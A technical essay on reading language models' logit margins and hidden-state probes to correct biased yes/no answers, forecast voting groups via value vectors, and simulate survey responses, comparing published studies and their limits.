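| Accuracy with a fitted cut-off | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

For the smallest model, the AUC is 0.5 for the written answers, 0.887 for the margins and 0.964 for the linear probe. The margins therefore achieve 83% of the probe's improvement over guessing. Most of the information is present in the logits and is lost only when the program turns them into a word.

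The remaining gap comes from the direction u, along which the model reads its answer. Along u, the averages for true and false conclusions are 1.72 standard deviations apart, compared with 2.28 along the probe's direction. In the 4B model, both directions separate them by 3.74 standard deviations.

With the larger models, the probe's lead over the margin shrinks to about 0.01, and the 95% confidence interval for that lead barely excludes zero. The 4B model answered 82 questions wrongly, and the probe got 63% of those right, or about 52. But the probe's overall accuracy was only 95.0%, compared with the model's 93.2%, so it must also have missed about 30 questions that the model answered correctly. For most purposes, that is a small gain for the work of collecting labelled examples and extracting hidden states.

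### An offset of 4.6 standard deviations

The threshold offset explains how Qwen3-0.6B can answer only YES even though its margins have an AUC of 0.887. The margins average 4.6 standard deviations above zero. If we assume the margins for true and false conclusions follow bell curves of equal width, we can roughly estimate both curves from the published figures.

| | Average margin | Probability of YES at that margin | Answer |
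|---|---|---|---|
| True conclusions | 3.35 | 97% | YES |
| False conclusions | 2.52 | 93% | YES |

The standard deviation within each group is about 0.48, so a false conclusion would have to fall more than five standard deviations below its group's average to get a NO, which practically never happens. If we move the cut-off from 0 to 2.93, halfway between the two averages, about 80% of each group falls on the correct side.

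Psychologists have long made the same distinction in signal detection theory, which separates how well an observer can tell two things apart from how readily the observer says yes. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies it to language models. If H is the share of true conclusions that get a yes, F the share of false ones, and z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, then:

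sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

A negative criterion means the model leans towards yes. When every answer is YES, the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F are both 1 and z is infinite, so we can't calculate sensitivity or the criterion from the answers alone. We can estimate both from the margins between the YES and NO logits, because these still vary.

The formulas work on text alone if a model gives at least a few answers of each kind. For the questions without a negation in Hasan and colleagues' results, they give Qwen3-0.6B a sensitivity of about 0.9 and a criterion of −2.3. Qwen3-4B has a sensitivity of 2.1 and a criterion of +1.1, because it said yes to only 47% of valid inferences and 1% of invalid ones. Its accuracy was 73%, and a better cut-off would have given about 85% under the same bell-curve assumption. With the prompt Villuri and colleagues used,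 however, the same model had almost no bias toward yes or no.

### Repairing the answers with one number

To correct the answers, Villuri and colleagues fitted a single cut-off on 29 structures and tested it on the thirtieth. This raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy from 50.0% to 81.0%. The best cut-off was 2.93 and varied by only about 0.02 depending on which structure they left out.

They also found a way to set the cut-off without labels. If half of the conclusions are true, the median margin is a natural cut-off, and it also gave 81.0%. This method requires knowing the share of true cases. If the film service knew from past records that 30% of its users watch a comedy next, it could predict yes for the 30% with the highest margins.

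The cut-off doesn't carry over well to other prompts. When the researchers reused a cut-off with a different phrasing, accuracy was 77% to 83% if the two phrasings had similar offsets, but 63% to 75% if the offsets differed by two standard deviations. Anyone who rewords the question should measure the offset again.

### Older corrections for biased answers

Researchers corrected language models in this way long before anyone compared them with linear probes. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) prompted GPT-3 with a few solved examples of tasks such as deciding whether a film review is positive. Reordering the examples could move accuracy from 54% to 93%. GPT-3 was biased towards labels that appeared often or near the end of the prompt, and towards words common in its training text. These biases usually shifted all the probabilities in the same direction. With one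 prompt, raising the probability required for "Positive" from 50% to 68% gave an accuracy of 94%.

Contextual calibration estimates a model's bias toward one label by replacing the review with an empty input such as "N/A". An unbiased model would give each label 50%, but GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%. The method then divides each label's probability for a real review by its probability for the empty input. A review with 60% for "Positive" scores 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 for positive and 0.40/0.382 = 1.05 for negative, so the answer changes to negative. With two labels, this is the same as moving the cut-off on the logit margin from 0 to 0.48. Contextual calibration raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

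Contextual calibration did poorly on the logic problems, bringing Qwen3-0.6B to only 55.9%. The estimated offset varied by two standard deviations depending on which empty input the researchers used. In our reconstruction, the averages for true and false conclusions are only 1.3 standard deviations apart, so a two-standard-deviation error can put the cut-off outside both groups. The model's bias towards YES seems to depend on having a real conclusion to judge, and the median of the margins on real problems captures that.

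*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes another reason raw probabilities mislead. When asked what someone should use to submerge themselves in water, a model may put most of its probability on "bathtub". If the options include "whirlpool bath" but not "bathtub", the right option gets little probability and can lose to "puddle". The paper corrects for this by dividing each option's probability after the question by its probability after a neutral phrase. Suppose the question raises "whirlpool bath" from 0.001% to 0.01% and "puddle" from 0.05% to 0.1%. "Whirlpool bath" then wins because its probability increased tenfold, while that of "puddle" only doubled.

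With the largest GPT-3, this raised accuracy on one set of science questions from 33.2% to 58.0%, but lowered it from 57.6% to 53.5% on a test of choosing how a text continues. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) points out that unlisted wordings can change the choice only if their combined probability exceeds the gap between the top two options. When the prompt restricts the answer to YES or NO, other wordings should have little probability, so the problem matters less for logit probing than for long multiple-choice answers.

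### Worked examples and written reasoning

If a misplaced cut-off causes the failure, moving the margins back towards zero should correct the answers. Villuri and colleagues predicted that worked examples would do this, and tested it by adding four to the prompt. They took the examples from two structures and measured the margins on the other 28.

| | No examples | Four examples |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold offset | +4.64 | +0.01 |
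| Margins above zero | 100% | 52.2% |
| AUC of the logit margin | 0.880 | 0.893 |
| Accuracy | 50.0% | 81.9% |

The examples moved the average margin almost exactly to zero, and accuracy ended up about where the fitted cut-off had put it. The examples also changed the order of the conclusions. The rank correlation between the old and new margins was 0.79, whereas shifting every margin by the same amount would have given a correlation of 1. This reordering barely improved the AUC.

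Examples can also move the cut-off the wrong way. In *In-Context Fixation* (2026), eight misleading examples reduced accuracy to 0% in models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. One correct example placed just before the question restored it to 100%, but one placed first had no effect. Contextual calibration removed the loss on an arithmetic task but left a loss of 40 percentage points on a task about categories, so examples may affect more than the cut-off.

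Written reasoning raised accuracy to 90.2%, so it did more than move the cut-off. The model still leaned slightly towards yes, with 701 YES answers and 495 NO. The linear probe had already reached 89.8% on the hidden states before any reasoning, so the reasoning may have helped the model use information it had already computed. Alternatively, the extra tokens may have helped by adding computation. Checking whether reasoning and the probe correct the same answers could help distinguish these explanations.

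### Ninety prompts

Villuri and colleagues then tested whether the offset also explains why models are so sensitive to the wording of a prompt. They used 120 configurations, combining five models (the three Qwen models, Phi-3.5-mini and SmolLM2-1.7B), three phrasings of the question, four pairs of answer labels and two orders of the options. The labels were meaningful words in 90 of the configurations.

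Across those 90, accuracy fell as the offset grew, with a rank correlation of −0.93, and was no better than chance once the offset passed about two standard deviations. This is partly arithmetic, because accuracy has to be close to 50% if half the conclusions are true and nearly all the margins lie on one side of zero. Rewording changed the offset much more than the ranking, which is a more informative result. Each model's accuracy varied two to eight times as much as the AUC of its margins. After the researchers corrected the cut-off for each configuration, the standard deviation of the 4B model's accuracy fell from 0.107 to 0.022.

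Telling a model how common each answer is can have a similar effect. In *Represented but misread* (2026), models judged whether AI had written a text. Changing the share of AI texts stated in the prompt from 20% to 80% shifted the criterion in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer at either share.

The 0.6B model already answered YES almost every time before post-training, so the offset doesn't originate there. Its offset then was +2.6 with a different prompt format, while the 4B model's was −0.2. Villuri and colleagues conclude that small models have the offset and that it disappears with scale. *RBCorr* (2026) also found less biased answers in larger models, although the models it tested leaned towards no. But the results of Hasan and colleagues suggest that scale doesn't reliably remove the bias. DeepSeek-R1-32B, with its reasoning turned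 off, had one of the strongest leanings towards yes among the 29 models they tested.

### Reversed letters and missing answers

In the remaining 30 configurations, the labels were arbitrary letters, with "B" meaning that the premises support the conclusion and "A" that they don't. With one order of the options, the 4B model's margins had an AUC of 0.03, so they ranked nearly every false conclusion above nearly every true one. Moving the cut-off doesn't help when the ranking is backwards, and accuracy stayed at about 50%. Reversing the sign of the margins would give an AUC of 0.97, but a researcher would need a few labelled cases to know that the sign was wrong.

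*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) describes multiple-choice answering as two stages. The model first selects an answer by its content, then matches it to a letter. The 4B model seems to have failed at the second stage. Generative classification also depends on that stage, so it's worth testing the method on cases with known answers before using it.

The 8B model failed in a different way, by sometimes writing neither YES nor NO. It did this in 113 of its 1,200 free replies, and each counted as an error. Its accuracy was therefore 84.8%, below the 4B model's 93.2%, although its margins were just as good. Among its other replies, 93.7% were correct. In tests by Hasan and colleagues, Qwen3-4B failed to give a usable answer up to 96% of the time until they restricted it to Yes and No. The poor written results on Yelp may have a similar cause. In such cases, forcing the model to choose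 helps as much as reading the logits.

### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

Villuri and colleagues use these comparisons to diagnose models whose answers are no better than guessing. They distinguish three regimes by the AUC of the margin and the AUC of a linear probe.

| Regime | Logit margin | Linear probe | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | High AUC | High AUC | A new cut-off or worked examples |
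| Concealed | AUC near 0.5 | High AUC | Access to the hidden states |
| Absent | Low AUC | About as low | Neither |

On the logic problems, Qwen3-0.6B is mostly miscalibrated, and a small amount of concealed information accounts for the probe's lead of 0.076. The letter reversal fits none of the three categories, because a margin AUC of 0.03 means the margin is informative but ranks almost every pair in the wrong order.

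"Absent" means only that a linear probe finds nothing beyond what the logits show when the model answers. A more complex classifier might still find something, and a model that can't judge a conclusion at once might be able to after writing out the steps.

To check that the diagnostic can return a negative result, the researchers built a second task from mazes. Qwen3-0.6B again output YES every time. The researchers designed the false answers so that they couldn't be identified from their wording, and a probe that saw only the proposed answer scored exactly 0.500. This removes the plausibility cue that complicated the logic results.

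| Maze task, Qwen3-0.6B | Logit margin AUC | Linear probe AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, 2–3 steps | 0.587 | 0.704 |
| Hard, 4–6 steps | 0.538 | 0.581 |

On the hard mazes, both readouts were close to guessing even though the probe had 1,600 examples, so a linear probe doesn't automatically find hidden knowledge. The easy mazes fit less well with the view that log-probabilities recover nearly everything. The margin covers only 43% of the distance between guessing and the probe, about half as much as on the logic problems, so the model's partial knowledge of the easy mazes was mostly concealed. Miscalibration was again a big part of the problem for a larger model with 1.7 billion parameters. It scored 52.5%, but its margins had an AUC of 0.799, and a fitted cut-off raised its accuracy to 70.9%.

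Ding and Zhang (2026) report what looks like large-scale concealment in *Causal Tongue-Tie*. They gave models 80 questions about imaginary worlds that contradict common sense, such as one where smoking prevents lung cancer. Linear probes were at least 97% accurate, while the models' yes/no answers were right 35% to 53% of the time. The gap was 62 percentage points in the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) and still 50 points in the largest (72 billion).

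An offset could explain some of these failures, because two of the models answered yes to every question. It can't explain the errors of Qwen2.5-0.5B, which answered yes to 43% of the questions and still got only 38% right. However, Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the labels they used to train the probe partly overlapped with the format of the question, so the probe may have learned to recognise the format. On controlled questions designed to rule out such shortcuts, the probe on Qwen2.5-14B and the model's own answers were both right every time, so there was no gap between them to explain.

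Their results also depended on how the question was asked. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.263 on an ordinary yes/no question, but 0.988 when it had to choose between two lettered statements about which thing caused the other. Rewording the question worked about as well as reading the hidden states.

### Limits of the logic experiment

All of Villuri and colleagues' problems are synthetic and in English, and their largest model has 8 billion parameters. Half of the conclusions in the main test were true, so it was easy to set the cut-off at the median. Predictions about people rarely come with a known base rate or such clear labels, and on natural text some models' answers even conflict with their hidden states. The results also apply only to judging conclusions. When the models wrote their own conclusions, visible features of the text predicted correctness better than linear probes did.

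The experiments don't show what inside the model sets the offset. The researchers changed the prompt or corrected the margins after the model had computed them, but they didn't alter the hidden states to see whether the cut-off would move. Worked examples shift the margins, but how they do so is unknown.

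## Estimating how groups of voters will vote

Researchers and political consultants have begun to ask language models how people of a given age, income or outlook would vote. A common method is to describe an imaginary voter, called a persona, and read the probabilities that the model gives to the party names. These token probabilities were the alternative to written answers in the film and logic studies, but here they are the baseline for predictions read from the model's hidden states.

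Sarah Ball, Simeon Allmendinger, Frauke Kreuter and Niklas Kühl call this alternative **mechanistic forecasting**. It measures how strongly a persona activates parts of the model that are linked to each party. The University of Bayreuth's *How AI Predicts Voting Decisions* (2026) gives the example of a model that answers "Party X" although it internally links the person just as strongly to Party Y.

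The team tested seven models on six national elections. The internal readout was often closer to survey results than the token probabilities, most consistently for age, education and employment in the United States and Britain. Elsewhere the results were mixed. The team also proposed a rule for when to use each readout, but the evidence for it is weak.

### From party positions to a forecast

Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which adds a weighted sum of stored vectors to the hidden state x:

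MLP(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + m₃v₃ + …

The vectors v are called **value vectors**. Training fixes them, so they are the same for every prompt, but the weights m depend on the prompt. Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues (2025), in *Human Preferences in Large Language Model Latent Space*, an earlier study of German voters, use a formula for the effect of one value vector on a token t with stored vector g(t):

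p(t) ∝ exp(g(t) · x) × exp(m g(t) · v)

If t is the name of a party and g(t) · v is positive, a larger m makes the name more likely. The formula is approximate because later layers also change the hidden state. Mechanistic forecasting looks for the value vectors associated with a party and then measures m for each persona.

To find them, the team first trains a linear probe for each party. The training examples come from voting-advice websites such as Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, where parties state and explain their positions. The model reads a political statement with one party's response and has to pick the party from a shuffled list. The probe learns to distinguish its party's responses from those of other parties using the model's hidden states. The probes' F1 scores, which combine the share of a party's responses a probe finds with the share of its identifications that are correct, were consistently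 above 96% on a held-out tenth of the examples. The training data contains no voters, so the method doesn't require knowing how anyone voted.

Next comes a comparison between the probe's weights w and every value vector in the layers from about halfway to nine-tenths of the way through the model:

cos θ = (w · v) / (|w| |v|)

This cosine similarity is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The team keeps only vectors whose similarity is extreme for their layer, using a cut-off of 2.5 interquartile ranges. If the similarities followed a bell curve, about one vector in 20,000 would pass.

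A vector can resemble the probe without affecting the model's answer. Villuri and colleagues left this question open for their linear probes, but the vote study includes a check. It reverses the vector's contribution, turning +mv into −mv, and compares the log-probability of the party's name before and after:

Δ log p = log p(party | x) − log p(party | x − 2mv)

The vector stays in the set only if the reversal makes the party's name less likely in the median held-out example.

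The last step uses the personas. A typical prompt gives a voter's age, gender, education, income, employment, ideology and views on immigration and inequality, and ends with "I vote for the party". The team writes each persona in ten different wordings and records the weights m. A party's activation score for one prompt is the average over its n value vectors:

A = (1/n) Σ m cos θ

The researchers put the weights from each layer on a common scale before averaging them. They then average the scores over all personas in a group and all ten wordings, weighting the groups as in the survey.

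Suppose Labour has two value vectors with cosine similarities of 0.4 and 0.2, and a persona in her thirties activates them with weights of 1.5 and 1.0. Her score is (1.5 × 0.4 + 1.0 × 0.2) / 2 = 0.4. Suppose also that personas under 50 score 0.5 on average and older ones 0.3, and that 40% of the people in the survey are under 50. The younger group contributes 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 and the older group 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. The estimated share of Labour's voters who are under 50 is therefore 0.20 / 0.38, or about 53%.

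The same calculation works for token probabilities, with the probability of "Labour" in place of the activation score. If the model gives Labour 90% for younger personas and 10% for older ones, the groups contribute 0.36 and 0.06, so the estimate is 0.36 / 0.42, or 86%.

### What counts as a win

The team's main test, like the Labour example, is about the make-up of each party's voters. A model can get the age mix of Labour voters right and still be far off on how many people vote Labour.

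For each attribute, party, model and country, the team measures how far each readout is from the survey and takes the difference:

Δ = D(token probabilities, survey) − D(internal readout, survey)

The internal readout wins if Δ is above zero. For ordered attributes such as age, D is the Wasserstein distance, which is larger when an error puts voters in a more distant age band. For unordered attributes such as gender, D is a distance based on the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If 55% of Labour's voters in the survey were under 50, the internal readout in our example would be off by 2 percentage points and the token probabilities by 31.

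The win rate is the share of comparisons that the internal readout wins. It counts a narrow win as much as a large one, so a readout can win most comparisons and still have the larger average error.

### Where the internal readout did better

The surveys cover elections in the United States (2024), Canada (2019), New Zealand (2020), the Netherlands (2021), Britain and Germany. The study ran more than 24 million configurations, with 280,000 combinations of persona attributes. The gains varied by attribute and country.

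| Attribute | Larger gains | Smaller or mixed gains |
|---|---|---|
| Age, education, employment | United States, Britain | New Zealand |
| Household income | Canada | United States |
| Political orientation | Britain | Netherlands |
| View on immigration | New Zealand | Germany |

The researchers' explanation is that a persona's age or education is weak evidence about many parties, and the model's token probabilities lose some of it. An opinion is more direct evidence. If the prompt describes someone as strongly left-wing, it is fairly clear which parties are likely, so the token probabilities should already reflect this. The explanation fits the strong results for demographic attributes, but not why the gain for views on immigration was so large in New Zealand and so small in Germany. The researchers suggest that the gain depends on how explicitly a country's politics ties an opinion to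 its parties, but six countries are too few to test that.

The team also estimated the share of each group that votes for a party, such as the share of pensioners who vote Labour. For nearly every party and model, the internal readout improved the estimate for at least some groups. This would be likely even if neither readout were better overall, because the eight attributes divide voters into about thirty groups, and two equally good but noisy readouts would each give the better estimate for about half of them.

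The chart of these results highlights the groups for which the internal readout had the smaller error. A forecaster would get the highlighted gains by always using the better readout for each group, but that requires knowing the survey result first.

### The effect of instruction tuning

In most countries, the internal readout's win rate was higher for instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow requests, than for their base models. The team concludes that this training moves the token probabilities away from how people actually vote.

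Other experiments support the idea that instruction tuning distorts token probabilities. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told models to draw answers from a given distribution, such as A 70% of the time and B 30%. They measured the total variation distance between each target and the distribution of 200 replies. For Llama-3.1-8B, which is also in the vote study, the average distance rose from 0.19 before instruction tuning to 0.34 after. For Qwen2.5-7B, it rose from 0.20 to 0.54.

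In OLMo-2, whose developers released every training stage, the distance grew at each stage of post-training, from 0.24 to 0.44. Further training on text without instructions did not increase it. Jang and colleagues also gradually added the weight changes from instruction tuning to base models, which raised the probability of Qwen2.5's most probable answer from 0.59 to 0.95. The narrowing therefore happens in the logits, before the program picks a word.

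Factual questions show a similar effect. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B's calibration error, the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right, rose from 0.018 before post-training to 0.262 after it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that instruction tuning also worsened calibration in six pairs of models but made their answers slightly more accurate.

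If so, a tuned model's token probabilities are an easy baseline to beat. A forecaster could instead read the base model's token probabilities without any probes or value vectors. The win rates compare two readouts of the same model, so they don't show whether a tuned model's internal readout would beat the base model's token probabilities.

Another option is to divide the logits by a temperature, which evens out the probabilities. In some of Jang and colleagues' tests on GPT-4o, the top two logits were 14 apart, and recovering a 70/30 split would take a temperature of about 17. OpenAI's interface allows at most 2, but anyone who has the logits can divide them by a higher temperature themselves. They would still need some survey data to choose the temperature.

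Instruction tuning also changes the internal readout. Ball and colleagues' 2025 study found that the value vectors of most base models leaned towards the AfD, Germany's right-wing populist party. After tuning, they shifted mainly towards the centre-right CDU, and also towards parties further left. A tuned model's internal readout therefore doesn't show what the model had learned before tuning. The readout closest to the actual vote came from Qwen2.5-7B, a base model.

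### A rule for choosing between the readouts

The team proposes to choose the readout by **normalized entropy**, which measures how evenly a distribution is spread over N categories:

H = −Σ p log₂(p) / log₂(N)

H is 0 if one category has all the probability and 1 if all categories are equally likely. Under the **entropy rule**, a forecaster should use the internal readout when the token probabilities give a distribution with H above 0.85. For gender, H is above this threshold for any split more even than about 72% to 28%.

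The rule and the explanation for tuned models can both be true of the same forecast, even though the rule picks out cases where probabilities are spread out and tuning concentrates them. Suppose a tuned model gives Labour 99% for every persona. Its probabilities are concentrated on one party, but Labour's predicted voters have the same age mix as the whole population, so the entropy across age groups is high. The token probabilities then contain almost no information about age, and even a weak internal signal could help.

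The evidence for the rule has a serious flaw. The regression of Δ on entropy included only cases where Δ was above zero, meaning those where the internal readout did better. It can therefore show that the readout's advantage in those cases is larger when entropy is high, but not that the readout does better more often or on average.

Suppose the internal readout wins two comparisons by 0.10 and loses three by 0.10 at high entropy, but wins all five by 0.02 at low entropy. The regression would estimate wins of 0.10 at high entropy and 0.02 at low entropy. A forecaster who followed it would choose the internal readout at high entropy, where it does worse on average.

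The researchers also replaced the token-based estimates with internal ones for attributes above the 0.85 threshold, and report that this consistently reduced the median error. This is better evidence, because their chart uses a separate colour for any cases where the error grew. A stricter test would choose the threshold using five elections and apply it to the sixth.

In the 2025 study, Ball and colleagues tested whether the entropy of the internal readout was related to how much the forecast changed when they reworded the prompt. Higher entropy went with more stable forecasts for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct but less stable ones for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. This is another reason to be careful with entropy, since a rule based on it may need to be checked for each model.

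### Do the vectors respond to politics or to names?

Several controls show that the probes and vectors aren't arbitrary. Shuffling the party labels or giving the probes random weights reduced performance to near chance. When personas answered 1,280 non-political questions, such as which ice cream they would order, amplifying the selected vectors raised the logits of the party names, while amplifying the same number of random vectors had no significant effect.

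These results show that the vectors affect the model's prediction of the party's name, but not that they represent the party's politics. The tokens closest to each party's value vectors in Qwen3-14B give some reason to doubt that they do. Some make political sense, such as "socialist" for New Zealand's Labour Party and "left" for both Die Linke and Kamala Harris. Others look like fragments of words that begin like the party's name. The list for New Zealand's National Party includes "avigator", "utilus" and "omencl", as in *navigator*, *nautilus* and *nomenclature*. Canada's Liberal Party and Britain's Liberal Democrats have the same list, which includes "raries" and "RARY", as in *libraries*. Germany's FDP and the Dutch Forum voor Democratie share "Fridays" and "(F".

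A vector that makes words beginning with N more likely would pass both checks. Reversing it would make "National" less likely, and amplifying it would make "National" more likely even in a question about ice cream. It could still help with forecasting if it becomes more active when the model is about to name that party, but it would then give an early reading of the model's answer rather than separate information about voters.

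The probes are also trained on party positions from the voting-advice websites, which the token probabilities don't draw on. To check whether this explains the internal readout's advantage, the team added one example of such data per party to the prompt and read the token probabilities again. This baseline did much better than chance but worse than mechanistic forecasting for most parties, which makes it less likely that the party data alone explains the gains. However, the probes saw far more than one example per party in training, so the two methods didn't have equal access to the data.

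### A forecast that ignores the voter

Kühl says in the University of Bayreuth press release that models "learn more about underlying relationships than they ultimately reveal". Greater accuracy from the internal readout doesn't always support this, because a readout can beat the token probabilities while capturing very little about how groups vote. In the Labour example, a forecast that ignored age would give Labour the same age mix as everyone else, with 40% under 50. That is 15 points off, about half the error of the token probabilities, which exaggerate the age difference.

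The 2025 study suggests that internal readouts can spread votes fairly evenly across parties. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the entropy of the predicted party shares was between 0.96 and 0.98 for every group of voters. Six parties with 25%, 20%, 18%, 15%, 12% and 10% of the vote would have an entropy of 0.97. In the German survey, the groups from strongly left to strongly right had entropies between 0.64 and 0.88, because people with clear political views concentrate on fewer parties. Two groups can have equal entropy and still prefer different parties, but Ball and colleagues conclude that most of the models differentiated little between groups.

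The newer method selects and scales the value vectors differently, which may make its forecasts less generic. Comparing it with a forecast that gives every party the population's mix of ages, incomes and other traits would show how many of its wins depend on information about the voter.

Token probabilities do sometimes vary with the persona. For Czech parliamentary elections, *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) reports that four models gave systematically different party probabilities for different voters, with education and age mattering most. The proposed explanation is that training data contains thousands of articles about who votes for whom, so the models only had to compress a known pattern. The same may be true of much of the vote study, because its Canadian, New Zealand and Dutch elections took place years before the models were released. The models were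 therefore reconstructing past results in those cases, not forecasting.

Where a survey already exists, ordinary statistics can also predict votes from age, education and income. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Persona Simulation in Opinion Prediction with GPT-4.1* (2026) compares GPT-4.1 with a multinomial logistic regression at predicting the votes of 2,882 people in the 2024 American survey. The vote study has no such baseline, so it doesn't show whether either readout of a language model is more accurate than a simple regression. A method that needs no voters' answers would be most useful where survey data is missing, because a regression can't be fitted there. Yet Allmendinger describes mechanistic forecasting as a complement to surveys and says that real surveys remain indispensable for underrepresented groups.

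## Simulating survey answers: token probabilities against written answers

The vote study used a model's probabilities for party names as the baseline for its internal readout. That baseline may be easy to beat, because when researchers use a model to simulate survey answers, its written answers often match people's real ones better than its token probabilities do. A verbalized distribution, in which the model writes a percentage for every option, usually matches a whole group's answers most closely.

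### Eight ways to question a simulated respondent

Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, compared eight ways of getting an answer from a simulated person. Each prompt gives details about one real survey participant, such as age, home state and political views, followed by a question about how that person answered.

Three of the methods read token probabilities. The most common one, first-token probabilities, adds up the probabilities of all first tokens of the reply that point to the same option, such as "donald" and "Tru" for Donald Trump. When the options are lettered, this is called generative classification. A restricted version limits the model's choice to tokens that begin a valid option. The answer-prefix method starts the model's reply with "My answer is" and reads the probabilities of the next token.

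Three other methods make the model write in a fixed format. In restricted choice it writes one of the options, in restricted reasoning it writes out its reasoning before choosing, and in verbalized distribution it writes a distribution over the options. The last two methods let the model reply freely, and the same model then classifies its reply, either as a single option or as percentages.

The researchers simulated votes in the 2016 American election (three options, including not voting) and the 2017 and 2025 German elections (nine and ten options). They also simulated answers to seven questions about social change from a 2021 American survey, which used a five-point scale. The Llama and OLMo models came out before the 2025 German survey, so they couldn't have learned its results in training. The study also included Qwen3 models. In total, it covered 32 million simulated answers from ten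 set-ups with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

Ahnert and colleagues scored predictions about individuals by computing an F1 score for each option and averaging these, so a small party counts as much as a large one. Some people are nearly impossible to predict, such as an extremely conservative Texan with strong Republican ties who voted for Clinton. The researchers therefore also averaged the predictions over groups, such as women or the residents of one state, and measured how far each average was from the group's real answers. They also tested whether their results held when they reversed the order of the options or added letters to them.

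### Token probabilities against the other methods

The study's regressions use first-token probabilities as the reference category. The numbers below show how much better each of the other methods did, in standard deviations, after accounting for the survey, the model and the way the prompt listed the options.

| Method | Individuals | Groups | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | 0 | 0 | 0 |
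| First-token, restricted | 0.75 | −0.03 | 0.46 |
| Answer prefix | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| Restricted choice | 1.54 | 0.85 | 1.18 |
| Restricted reasoning | 1.58 | 1.09 | 1.10 |
| Verbalized distribution | 1.44 | 1.43 | 0.66 |
| Free reply, classified as one option | 1.44 | 0.88 | 1.38 |
| Free reply, classified as percentages | 1.27 | 1.10 | 0.93 |

All five methods that use written answers beat first-token probabilities by a statistically significant margin on every measure. Verbalized distributions were best for groups. The regressions leave out runs in which more than 10% of the replies were unusable, so formatting failures alone can't explain the ranking.

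The gap varies a lot between surveys. For Llama 8B and the 2025 German election, the average distance from a group's real answers in the regression is 0.58 with first-token probabilities and 0.28 with verbalized distributions. For the 2016 American election, the figures are 0.32 and 0.29, and the difference isn't statistically significant. Restricted reasoning and classified free replies did significantly worse than first-token probabilities for that election.

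It's hard to tell why the gap is larger on the German surveys, because they have more answer options and their prompts are in another language. The wording may also have put the token probabilities at a disadvantage. In the German prompts that Ahnert and colleagues list, the final instruction is in English for the token-probability methods and in German for the others.

The results for each survey count unusable replies as errors, which explains part of the gap in predicting individuals. In the regression, first-token probabilities get an F1 score of 0.04 for Llama 8B on the 2017 German election, while random guesses would get about 0.1. With larger models, token probabilities could predict individuals about as well as written answers do.

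Written reasoning helped less here than on the logic problems. Turning on Qwen3's reasoning did not consistently improve the group predictions and sometimes made them worse. Free replies took far more computing time than restricted choice and predicted individuals no better.

### When the first token is not the answer

Restricted choice gives one option 100% for each simulated person, so its individual predictions are even sharper than the token probabilities. It still did better for groups, because averaging over many different people restores some variety. The score for individuals uses only the top option, so sharpness doesn't affect it. The token probabilities must therefore often have ranked the wrong option first.

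One cause is that the first token may not contain the answer. Xinpeng Wang, Bolei Ma and colleagues showed in *My Answer is C* (2024) that first-token probabilities often misrepresent what instruction-tuned models go on to write, and warned that this is especially likely when the model may refuse a sensitive question. Suppose a model is about to write "My answer is C". It might give "My" a probability of 97%, A 2%, and B and C 0.5% each. A researcher who keeps only the letters and rescales their probabilities to total 100% would record 67% for A.

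*Look at the Text* (2024), a follow-up, found that written answers also changed less than first-token answers when researchers altered the question. The exception was Mistral, whose first tokens matched its written answers and were about as robust. First-token probabilities can therefore work if the reply begins with the answer, as with the moral ratings Costa and colleagues collected.

The answer prefix should help with this problem, but Ahnert and colleagues found that it reliably improved only the group predictions. The prefix doesn't remove a model's preference for a particular letter or position.

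They measured the effect of such preferences with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 if a simulated person always gives the same answer and 0 if the answers agree no more than they would by chance. For models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, kappa was 0.27 for first-token probabilities, 0.60 for verbalized distributions and 0.74 for restricted choice. Written answers also changed with the format, but less often.

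Ahnert and colleagues scored the original and reversed orders separately. Averaging the probabilities over both orders would cancel some of the position bias. They could also have estimated the model's bias towards each option and subtracted it, which extends the cut-off correction for YES and NO to longer lists. They tried neither correction, so the poor results they found apply only to raw token probabilities.

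### A coin flip and a five-option question

Token probabilities can be a poor estimate of how opinion divides, even when the most probable option is the right one. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, demonstrated this with a biased coin. They told a model the chance of heads and asked it to simulate a flip. The probabilities it assigned to H and T were far from the stated chances. The model did much better when it wrote the chances as percentages or wrote out a sequence of 30 flips.

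The same thing can happen with a real survey question. In 2020, the American National Election Study asked people to choose among five positions on abortion, and *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (Li, Li and Qiu, 2025) gives the number who chose each one. The table compares the share of people who chose each position with two invented predictions. The token probabilities come from logits of 14, 17, 16, 20 and 12.

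| Abortion should be | Survey | Token probabilities | Verbalized distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never permitted | 9.7% | 0.2% | 10% |
| Only for rape, incest or danger to the woman's life | 22.7% | 4.6% | 25% |
| Also for other reasons, if the need is clear | 13.8% | 1.7% | 20% |
| Always a personal choice | 50.1% | 93.4% | 40% |
| Other | 3.7% | 0.0% | 5% |
| **Distance from the survey** | | **0.43** | **0.10** |

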